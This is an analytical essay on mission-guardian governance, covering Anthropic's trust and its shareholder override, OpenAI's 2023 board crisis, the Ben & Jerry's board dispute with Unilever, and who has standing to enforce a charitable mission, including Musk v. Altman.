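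The charter settled part of the argument. Under the 2024 version, changing the trust's share class required a "Transfer Approval Threshold" of stockholder votes and the support of at least 75 percent of the board. By late 2025 the threshold was either 85 percent of the voting stock or three separate votes, which required 75 percent of the founders' shares, half of the first round of preferred shares, and 75 percent of the other voting preferred shares. It also became public that Amazon and Google held no voting shares. The board requirement was a strong protection too, because 75 percent of a seven-member board means six directors, so the three whom the trust didn't elect would have needed three of the trust's four to join them. AI Lab Watch thought the protections were consistent with a real attempt to give the trust some independence.

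loops, who went through the September 2026 version of the charter, found no provision that let other shareholders overrule the trust, so the 85 percent figure was not the vote needed to do that. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required both a supermajority and the trust's own consent. The override that Morley and colleagues had described, which doesn't need the trustees' consent, therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. The published thresholds applied to a method that the trustees could block anyway, and gave no reassurance about the override.

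Anthropic published the trust agreement when it applied to sell shares to the public. On 22 October, when Anthropic had already begun presenting to investors, Bilanz still reported that the trust's rules were undisclosed. The company filed its S-1 four days later with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement as Exhibit 99.1 and the founders' agreement as Exhibit 99.2.

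The most important term in the filing specifies who can use the override. If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, the founders and employees can use it without the investors whom AI Lab Watch had worried about.

The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic deliberately stayed silent. The text had existed since 2023, critics had asked for it since 2024, and Anthropic released it when the company needed public investors. The motive is harder to infer. The thresholds in the charter were stronger than the critics had feared, which counts against the idea that Anthropic was hiding something embarrassing. The company may have preferred not to discuss its control arrangements until it had to.

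### What the share sale changed

The November 2026 share sale added to this structure a Class F share, which the founders hold through an LLC and which carries 50.1 percent of the general vote. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute that percentage. The filing warned buyers of ordinary shares that they generally won't affect any outcome, "regardless of how they vote".

The founders' votes no longer depend on their wealth. Lichtenberg reports that the seven founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly 10 percent of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. If they do, they will together own about 2 percent of the company and still cast more than half of the general vote. The founders may also keep control of some of the donated votes, since two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits have Dario Amodei voting the shares of two charities.

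The trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors. Zinner notes that one of the four seats needs an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. If loops is right about Liddell, the trust chose them both.

*Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, September 2026) described the planned employee shares, now Class E, as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. This description fits Mowshowitz's reading of the override.

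### If the trust's directors wanted to halt a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that the founders want to release, but the trust's four directors think it is too dangerous and want to stop the release. The table shows how the dispute would proceed from the first vote to the last.

| Step | Who prevails | Where the rule is | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full board votes | The trust's directors, 4–3 | Charter | How each director voted |
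| The board votes with one of the trust's seats empty | The chief executive, who breaks the 3–3 tie | Charter of September 2026 | Nothing about the old rule; it applies only if the new charter kept it |
| The founders try to remove the trust's directors | The trust | S-1 | Nothing |
| The founders lobby the trustees to replace the directors | Whichever side most trustees support | Trust agreement | What the founders tell them in private |
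| The founders and employees vote to overrule the trust | The founders, if enough employees agree | Trust agreement and charter, as Mowshowitz reads the filing | How employees would vote |

Anthropic's rules establish who wins the vote more clearly than how directors should decide it. Directors must balance competing interests, but the rules don't say how much weight to give each one. A court could therefore accept either a halt or a release, and the founders could hardly argue that the halt was illegal. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must ignore shareholders' interests on safety issues.

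The first vote could also easily go the other way. If one of the four agreed with the founders, was absent or had resigned, the vote to halt would fail or end in a tie. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release on its own. KSL's description of Anthropic's committee includes no such power, so Narasimhan and Liddell might have to persuade two more directors.

If the executives ignored the board's decision, the board could dismiss the chief executive, since its job is to choose and oversee the company's leaders. The founders couldn't retaliate by removing the four directors, because that right generally belongs to the trust. They would do better to try to persuade the trustees. With one of the five trustee seats empty, as in October, they would need to convince three of the four trustees.

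If that failed, the founders could turn to the override. Their LLC votes the Class F share as a block if most of them agree, so four of the seven can cast the whole 50.1 percent. If three favoured the override, three opposed it and one abstained, the deadlock rule would apply. If ordinary shareholders then voted 60 to 40 for the override, the founders' votes would also be split 60 to 40. Investors who normally can't affect the outcome would therefore decide how the founders' votes were split.

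Many of the employees who can vote know more about the model than the directors do. But they also have reasons to side with the founders, who run the company, and employees who own ordinary shares would lose money if delaying a release hurt the share price. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival. The people who object most strongly to a release might therefore lose their votes by leaving in protest.

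Money could also affect the outcome without a vote. After the share sale, another $10 billion in financing from Google still depended on conditions. Google's contract lets it tie funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, but Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether halting a model would put some of this money at risk. The risk probably wouldn't be decisive, because Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale. Zinner also cautions that suppliers' contractual rights aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

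Under the same rules, the trust's directors could outvote the founders 4–3 to release a model the founders thought was too dangerous. The executives could probably delay the release for a while by asking for more tests, but the trust's majority protects the public only if its directors are at least as careful as the founders.

### Whether the override rescues the trust or empties it

Jesse Fried has criticised mission guardians whom nobody can remove. His main example is the independent board that Unilever accepted when it bought Ben & Jerry's. He called the arrangement ill-considered and told Fortune (2026) that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted", however much damage they did to Unilever. On this view, Anthropic's trust is workable because investors can override it. They can accept a guardian that occasionally costs them money if they know they can stop one that threatens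 to ruin the company. Without that assurance, the trust might never have existed, or Anthropic might not have raised the money to train its models.

The critics' answer is that a guardian who can be overruled whenever it matters isn't much of a guardian. A little arithmetic shows when they are right. Suppose halting a model would prevent 100 units of harm, and the trust's power over later decisions is worth another 60. If the directors order a halt and lose to the override, they fail to prevent the harm and the trust also loses its power. With an override probability of q, the halt is worth

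100 × (1 − q) − 60 × q,

which is positive as long as q is below about 0.63. For a model that would do only 30 units of harm, q has to be below about 0.33. If the chance of an override is 50 percent, the directors will halt the more dangerous model and let the other one go. If it is 90 percent, they will let both go, and the trust is empty in practice even though its formal powers are intact.

The word "powerless" was therefore too strong for the trust that AI Lab Watch described in 2024, as another reader objected at the time. That reader would have used it only if investors could easily overrule the trust, for example by a simple majority. An 85 percent threshold would keep q low unless almost all investors opposed the trustees. The override's effect depends on how many investors must agree to it and what they want.

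The founders' Class F share changes both. While it exists, ordinary shareholders can't reach a majority without the founders. If Anthropic had kept the 85 percent threshold and counted the founders' share towards it, the founders would also have needed about 70 percent of the ordinary votes. On Mowshowitz's reading, they need the employees instead. The trust is now much safer from investors than the critics feared, as long as the founders want to keep it.

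This also weakens Fried's case, because the people who can use the override are no longer the people it was meant to reassure. If a trustee-led board did something ruinous, public shareholders would have to depend on the founders and employees to use it. The founders and employees probably would if the company's survival were at stake, since the founders' life's work and the employees' jobs depend on it. They would have less reason to step in over a delay that only lowered the share price.

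For safety, the most important disagreement is one in which the founders are wrong about a model and the trust's directors are right. Even in that case, the founders can overrule the trust if they persuade enough employees. The trust therefore limits the founders mainly when employees are willing to oppose them, which the documents can't guarantee.

If the founders and employees openly overruled a halt and the model then did serious damage, investigators would know which groups had voted to release it. Accountability would suffer more if the trust's directors expected to lose and dropped their objection beforehand. The release would then look like an ordinary decision with the whole board's support, and outsiders might never learn that most of the directors had wanted to stop it. Anthropic could reduce this risk by promising to publish any formal objection to a release from the trust's directors,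 even one they later withdrew.

### After the founders

The Class F share lapses once too few founders remain in the LLC, and ordinary shareholders then elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. KSL reports that the board will also split at that point into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so about a third of the directors will be up for election each year. If each group contained one of the shareholders' three seats, a hostile investor would need three annual elections to win them all, and the trust would still choose the other four directors.

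The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Anthropic has planned for the share ending up with someone who doesn't care about the mission. The new holder could choose most of the directors, but the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

The founders' departure would also affect the override. If the override can't work without the Class F share, it will lapse with that share. The trustees would then choose their own successors and most of the board, and nobody could overrule them, making them the kind of guardian Fried objects to. If the override passes to ordinary shareholders instead, the size of the required majority will matter again, as it did in 2024.

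## Two boards that used their mission powers: OpenAI in 2023 and Ben & Jerry's in 2021

Anthropic's trust had not yet faced an open conflict with investors when Fried discussed it with Gioino in June 2026. Two other boards have used their power to protect a mission against the people who ran or owned the business. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. In July 2021, the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker, tried to stop sales in territory that Israel captured in 1967. Neither board got what it wanted. OpenAI's directors clearly had the right to act but couldn't make the dismissal last. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors and the company's owner, Unilever, disagreed about who had the right to decide.

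### The dismissal of Sam Altman

At noon on Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit told Altman by video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and removing him from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation. The sixth director, Greg Brockman, wasn't on the call. He lost his position as chairman and resigned as the company's president the same day.

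The board had the right to dismiss Altman without asking anyone. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the dismissal a minute before the public did, according to Fortune (2023). Altman accepted the board's authority. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he recalled thinking that "the board gets to do this" and starting to plan a new research project.

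The board's public statement gave one reason for firing Altman, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no examples. Much of what it left out emerged later through a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against OpenAI and lost at trial in May 2026. Musk's lawyers had an interest in making Altman look dishonest, but the former directors and executives testified under oath, and their accounts broadly agree.

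Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman answered that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

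McCauley also said that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. Without that information, the board had formal authority but little real authority, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. To delay a product, the directors would have needed facts that normally reached them through Altman. Dismissing him was one of the few important decisions they could make without his help.

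### What the directors had to go on

They relied heavily on a 52-page memo by Sutskever, who had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In sworn testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said the three independent directors had asked him for the memo. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear".

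Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever included her account of what other executives had said or experienced, but didn't check it with them. One section concerned GPT-4 Turbo and the internal board that reviewed models for safety before release. At the trial, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released this model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that if this was true, no board could accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

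This suggests two possible reasons for the board's silence. Altman could have disputed much of the memo if the board had published it, and publication would have exposed Murati as the main source just after the board had made her interim chief executive. Sutskever said the directors rushed the dismissal because they had little experience of boards. Altman made a similar point on the podcast, adding that the board had shrunk from nine members to six over about a year because its members couldn't agree on whom to add.

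### The reversal

According to Altman, two directors called him the next morning to discuss his return. On Sunday the board instead appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". The remaining directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

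On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. The same day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Fan and Nguyen put the count at nearly 670 of 700, but by either count more than nine in ten signed. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. They told the directors "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to be safe.

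By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed. Two new directors joined the board. The employees had named one of them, Bret Taylor, in their letter. Altman says the old directors suggested the other, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

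During the crisis, the directors and executives argued about what the board's power was for. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. OpenAI's documents partly supported her view, since they put the mission ahead of investors' profits, but they included no test for when the mission required destroying the company.

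Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that she wasn't right in November 2023. He had a good case, because if OpenAI had been destroyed, most of its researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have dismissed anyone.

### Would an explanation have saved the decision?

A fuller explanation might have won the board some support, but probably not enough. Suppose OpenAI could have carried on if half of its 770 employees had stayed. The board would then have had to change the minds of 315 of the 700 who signed, or 45 percent.

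This looks unlikely, because Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence best and both signed the letter. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots, and Sutskever had written the memo. Sutskever remained critical of Altman, testifying in 2026 that his conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal". By Sutskever's account, the executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and he thought its destruction would defeat the mission. He seems to have changed his mind more about the harm the dismissal would do than about the reasons for it.

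Microsoft's offer gave the employees much of their bargaining power because it made their threat to resign believable. Someone who resigns in protest usually has to find another job and leave colleagues behind, but these employees could expect to move together and continue similar work. According to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, Nadella testified that he made the offer to prevent OpenAI's collapse, which also threatened Microsoft's investment.

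Altman conceded in 2024 that although the board could legally fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about it at the trial, he said that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Both statements were right, because the board kept its formal authority throughout but had lost real authority to people who could leave.

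The board's silence still did damage. Employees had to judge the firing without the evidence, and the board's vague phrase about candour made the decision easy to dismiss as arbitrary. OpenAI could have prevented part of this with a more precise reporting duty. If a written rule had required management to tell the board about every launch ten days in advance, the directors could have named the product and date of a breach without needing Murati's screenshots to prove it.

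It was also unclear to whom the board owed an explanation. The attorneys general could have questioned the directors, so Altman was not quite right when he said on the podcast that the directors of a nonprofit "don't really answer to anyone but themselves". But employees and investors had no right to an answer. In Bovens's terms, employees and investors could impose severe consequences on the board, but they were not a forum to which it had to explain itself. The public learned most of the board's reasons only because a competitor sued.

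### The ice cream maker with two masters

OpenAI's board knew it had the authority to dismiss Altman. The power of Ben & Jerry's directors was less clearly defined. It dated from 2000, when Unilever accepted an 11-member board to secure its purchase of the company. Unilever appointed two of the directors but couldn't remove the other nine, who were independent and chose their own successors.

Fried and Reiter reconstruct the agreement from its original documents. Unilever appointed the chief executive and had "primary responsibility" for finance, operations and anything the agreement didn't assign to the board. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways the board reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity.

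The agreement therefore gave Unilever the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide anything that wasn't listed. But it didn't specify who would make a decision that belonged on both lists. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. This was plainly an operational matter, but the board objected that the closure would devastate the local economy and so violate the social mission. By the board's account, Unilever gave way. The two sides handled such disagreements in private for about two decades, although the directors sometimes considered suing.

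The dispute over Israel was harder to contain. Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held a licence to make and sell the ice cream since the late 1980s. In 2020 the board asked management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. The company removed the territories from Zinger's licence that October, but he went on selling there, because Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it wouldn't renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

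The announcement included a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". Unilever's chief executive at Ben & Jerry's added this against the board's wishes. The same day, the board told NBC that the statement didn't reflect its position and Unilever declared itself fully committed to Israel, so outsiders heard three versions of the company's policy.

Several US states, including New York, ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund had held $111 million of its shares. The states were punishing Unilever for a decision it had opposed. Zinger, whose contract as a licensee was about to expire, also sued. Unilever settled in June 2022 by making him the owner of the rights he needed to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories, under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

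### A border that no court drew

The directors sued Unilever a week later for breach of the 2000 agreement. Both sides had reasonable arguments. The agreement explicitly gave the board a say over licensing. Fried and Reiter argue that the social mission had to stay consistent with its history, which concerned matters such as sustainability, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and that the company's articles called the mission "nonpartisan". Ben & Jerry's had also promised in 2000 to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel. Fried isn't entirely disinterested, since he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to a dispute that the paper covers.

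The parties settled in December 2022, so no court decided who was right about the licence. Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights organisations. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose them, subject to Unilever's consent, which it agreed not to withhold "unreasonably". Unilever also promised to buy Palestinian almonds, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year on them or on their growers for at least ten years.

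The settlement introduced another vague standard, the word "unreasonably", which caused the next dispute. Mittal chose two organisations that supported boycotting Israel, and Unilever refused. An arbitrator found the refusal reasonable in March 2024. Mittal then chose two more, Unilever refused again, and in November the board filed a second lawsuit, which was still open in May 2026.

The vague division of authority explains why both sides could claim the decision and why they spent years in litigation, but not why Unilever prevailed. Unilever's appointee ran the company and its website, and Unilever could transfer the Israeli business before a judge had ruled on the agreement. By the directors' account, it also stopped paying them during the first lawsuit. The directors had some bargaining power, as the settlement shows, because they could prolong an embarrassing dispute.

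In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent changed the bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The other independent directors resigned instead of signing a new code of conduct. By late January 2026 only the parent's two appointees remained on the board. The former directors are challenging the changes in court, so their protection from removal, which had seemed one of the clearest terms of the agreement, is now in dispute.

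*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws a lesson from Ben & Jerry's that is nearly the opposite of Fried and Reiter's. It argues that a two-tier structure leaves a subsidiary's mission exposed to an unchecked parent, and that the subsidiary needs more legal protection. The settlement with Zinger supports this view, because Unilever could defeat the directors' decision first and argue about its right to do so afterwards.

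### Can guardians defeat their own mission?

Critics usually worry that mission guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares will wear them down. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can't easily reward people for meeting a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity, and investors can't dismiss guardians who choose their own successors. So neither pay nor fear of dismissal restrains guardians from taking a step that costs investors a lot of money.

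Fried and Reiter argue that such a step can also hurt the mission, citing what happened next in the two cases. Zinger gained permanent rights, and OpenAI lost safety-minded directors and researchers while Altman stayed. They call the combined harm "double trouble" and conclude that guardians can be "worse than useless". They expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors can't remove, and they see an override like Anthropic's as a way to reduce the risk.

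The argument identifies a real danger, but there is too little evidence to show how common it is. Fried and Reiter count only three companies with guardians of this kind, and only OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's gave investors no way to remove the guardians. If every such company had a 50% chance of a crisis, there would be a 25% chance that both had one. The two companies operated under these arrangements for a combined 32 years or so, which is about one crisis per company every 16 years.

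The count also depends on a narrow definition. Fried and Reiter leave out companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling trust or foundation needs the company's profits. They include only missions that people understood from the start to conflict sharply with investors' interests. Yet they also write that nobody in 2000 would have imagined the later conflict at Ben & Jerry's, whose listed priorities were mostly things like sustainable farming. A broader definition would add many quiet successes.

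The two cases also offer no comparison with companies that lack guardians. Fried and Reiter doubt that ordinary directors, whom investors could replace, would have caused either crisis. They may be right, but such directors might have avoided a crisis at OpenAI by never challenging Altman. To find out whether guardians improve safety, researchers would have to compare what labs with and without them released, and how much harm resulted.

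The harm to investors is also uncertain. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it published disappointing results in the same period, and the news report that Fried and Reiter cite attributes the drop to rising commodity prices. OpenAI's investors faced a serious risk of loss, but the loss didn't happen. By May 2026 the company was valued at $852 billion, according to Luciano-Adams.

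At Ben & Jerry's, the outcome fairly clearly harmed the mission as the directors saw it, though calling it "the opposite" of their aim is a little strong. Sales in the territories would probably have continued if the directors had done nothing. The directors lost the chance to end those sales later, but gained some money for causes they supported.

The harm to safety at OpenAI is harder to establish, because Fried and Reiter infer it mainly from who left. Fried told Gioino that all the board members who cared about safety were gone, but D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, was still a director when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Sutskever and Murati founded competing companies, where they may have made AI safer or more dangerous. Sutskever had also spent a year wanting Altman gone, so he might have left anyway.

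Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, gave more direct evidence at the trial. She testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, and that OpenAI later closed both her team and another that worked on keeping AI under human control. But she had also seen the company shift from research towards products over several years, so the teams might have closed even without the crisis. The new board may also have strengthened safety oversight when it defined the powers of the Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. Nobody has measured whether OpenAI became more or less safe overall.

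Both boards also had less power than Fried and Reiter's warning about boards doing too much might suggest. They could announce a decision but depended on other people to carry it out. Fried and Reiter acknowledge in a footnote that Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. OpenAI's directors seem to have similarly misjudged their power over their employees.

OpenAI's investors had no formal way to overrule the board in 2023, yet Altman was back in five days, which weakens the case for an investor override as a remedy. An override might still have made the reversal easier to trace, because a vote has a threshold and a list of eligible voters. The reversal instead came through a job offer, an employees' letter and private negotiations, and two years later lawyers were still asking witnesses why the board had given in.

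## Who can enforce a mission in court

No court has decided what the mission required in either conflict. Ben & Jerry's directors settled their first lawsuit, and OpenAI's directors never sued anyone. A judge could publicly decide what a mission requires, but only if the person suing has standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim. The people a mission is supposed to benefit usually don't have it.

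### Who has standing

The state attorney general is the main enforcer of a charity's mission. Until 1964, only the attorney general could sue in California to enforce a charitable trust, which is property that its holder must use for a stated charitable purpose. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* explains that in 1964 the state's supreme court extended standing to people with a "special interest" in the trust, such as its trustees, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to a single official.

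Donors can sue in narrower circumstances. One donor paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, and the money was to go to another medical school if UCLA didn't meet the gift's conditions. UCLA accepted the money but didn't hire anyone qualified, and a California court let the donor sue. A gift for the university's general purposes wouldn't have created a trust, so a donor's rights depend heavily on the terms agreed when the gift was made.

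California has stricter rules on self-dealing, meaning transactions by a charity in which one of its directors has a financial interest. The attorney general can sue. If the attorney general is a party to the case, the charity, its members, its directors and its officers can also sue, as can anyone with the attorney general's permission to bring the case ("relator status"). A director who discovers self-dealing but loses her seat before she sues would apparently need that permission.

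Only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors over how they balance profit against other interests. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Going public therefore makes a lawsuit much easier, since 2 percent of OpenAI was worth about $17 billion at its May 2026 valuation of $852 billion. But stockholders seldom have a reason to complain that a company put profit first, and they can also sue on the grounds that it failed to do so.

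Anthropic's trust is also hard to enforce. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can take the trustees to court, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. If the trustees neglected safety, the company would have to sue the people who elect most of its board, and the stockholders would have to object to neglect that might be making them money. A safety advocate who bought shares to sue would first have to hold them for the required period.

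### What Musk said OpenAI had promised

*Musk v. Altman* tested what a donor can do. Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020 and sued in August 2024. His complaint once contained 26 claims. MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) lists the four claims against OpenAI that survived in January 2026: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (misleading someone you owe a special duty) and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit). A claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties also survived. The verdict on OpenAI covered only the trust and enrichment claims.

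Musk said he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it be open source, sharing its technology publicly. His written evidence was mostly emails. In June 2015 Altman described his plans for a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied "Agree on all". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers noted in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that no contract or gift document existed. Fortune (2025) reports that she remarked on Musk giving so much money "on a handshake".

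Later assurances were friendly but vague. When Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI in September 2017, Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Greg Brockman, another founder, said he would "like to continue" with it, and said in January 2018 that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. Neither said what would happen if OpenAI needed more money than donors would give. In its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI similarly promised to seek to open source the technology "when applicable", without specifying who would decide when that was.

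Brockman's private notes suggest that he deliberately avoided a firm promise. In November 2017 he wrote "don't want to say that we're committed", because if OpenAI became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". This is unusually direct evidence of a motive for vagueness, but an honest person would also avoid a promise he might not keep. The judge held only that the notes could suggest an intent to deceive, and left the question for trial. Musk hadn't treated the structure as fixed either, since he had proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, his car company.

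In March 2025, the judge called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. She therefore refused to block OpenAI's restructuring but offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, about six months before the trial began.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and rejected Musk's claims as filed too late. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), they didn't get past the first question on the verdict form. They never decided whether OpenAI had made Musk a binding promise, what the promise meant or whether OpenAI had broken it.

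The jury's verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. According to Michigan Public (2026), she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Microsoft also won. The Daily Journal reports that the jury found the claim against Microsoft was filed too late as well, whereas Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* says the jury didn't need to decide that claim.

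Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. The American Bazaar gives the resulting cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. Whether the trust claim was in time depends on when the three-year period began, as the table shows.

| If the three years began in | Because | Deadline | Was August 2024 in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Altman sent Musk draft terms for a for-profit arm | August 2021 | No |
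| March 2019 | OpenAI announced its capped-profit company | March 2022 | No |
| September 2020 | Musk wrote that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI | September 2023 | No |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion | January 2026 | Yes |

Musk argued for the last date, saying the breach wasn't complete, or he wasn't aware of it, until the 2023 investment removed the profit caps. He had a point about disclosure, since the judge found no evidence that Altman had told him the details of the caps or that OpenAI had moved substantially all of its nonprofit's assets into the for-profit. But Musk had commented publicly about Microsoft almost a year before the cut-off.

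OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" and said Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. The jury found that Musk had brought the claims too late but made no finding about why. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal might be hard to win.

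An appeal probably won't settle what the promise meant. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the appeals court will consider only a narrow point of law, such as when someone in Musk's position should have realised that OpenAI was no longer the same organisation. If Musk won on that point, a court would still have to try the rest of the case.

### How a vague promise runs out of time

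If OpenAI had promised in writing never to create a for-profit subsidiary, it would have broken that promise on a single day in March 2019, and Musk would have known he had until March 2022 to sue. A breach of a promise to "remain a nonprofit" is much harder to date. In 2019 a nonprofit still controlled the business and investors' returns were capped, so a judge might well have found no breach yet.

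When a company changes gradually, the time limit for challenging a breach can run out before the case is strong enough to be worth bringing. Under the rule the judge set out for the fraud claim, the three years begin once a person learns, or has enough warning, that a statement was false. A plaintiff needs much more than a warning to win. Suppose a lawsuit costs 30 and winning it is worth 100, and the chance of winning is 10 percent in 2019, 25 percent in 2021 and 60 percent in 2023. Of those years, suing is worthwhile only in 2023, but if the three years began in 2019, they ended in 2022.

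Musk's case isn't a clear example of this. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and he could easily have afforded a lawsuit he was likely to lose. Time limits also protect people who rely on an arrangement that nobody has challenged. By August 2024, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and hundreds of people had chosen to work there.

The form of the promise also made it unclear whom it was for. Musk had the emails, but the certificate of incorporation said the technology would benefit the public. When it asked for judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk lacked standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. It pointed out that he had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, which legally own what donors put into them. The judge rejected this argument, partly because accepting it would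 have made many other charitable trusts harder to enforce.

If the promise was owed to Musk, it was fair to ask what he knew. Altman sent him the draft terms in 2018 and a draft of the announcement in 2019, and he replied to neither. But if the promise was owed to the public, one donor's failure to reply is a poor reason for the claim to lapse. The public could not bring the claim itself, but the attorney general could have, and section 12596 of California's Government Code allows ten years for such a case.

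### Would wider rights to sue help?

There is a good argument for keeping standing narrow. If anyone who disliked a decision could sue over it, directors would spend much of their time and the charity's money on lawsuits, and might avoid difficult decisions. Customers could sue a safety committee for delaying a model, activists could sue it for not delaying longer, and competitors could sue to slow a rival down. The 1964 California decision mentioned the need to protect charities from "harassing litigation", which the court expected mainly from the general public.

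Musk's lawsuit supports part of this argument. xAI, a competing lab he founded in 2023, joined him as a plaintiff. In February 2025, he and other investors offered to buy all of OpenAI's assets for $97.4 billion while he was asking the court to stop OpenAI from transferring them to a for-profit. The judge thought the offer undermined his claim that a transfer would do irreparable harm. BNN Bloomberg's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025) reports that she later let OpenAI pursue a counterclaim that his lawsuits and "sham bid" were part of a harassment campaign. Her decision didn't establish that the accusation was true.

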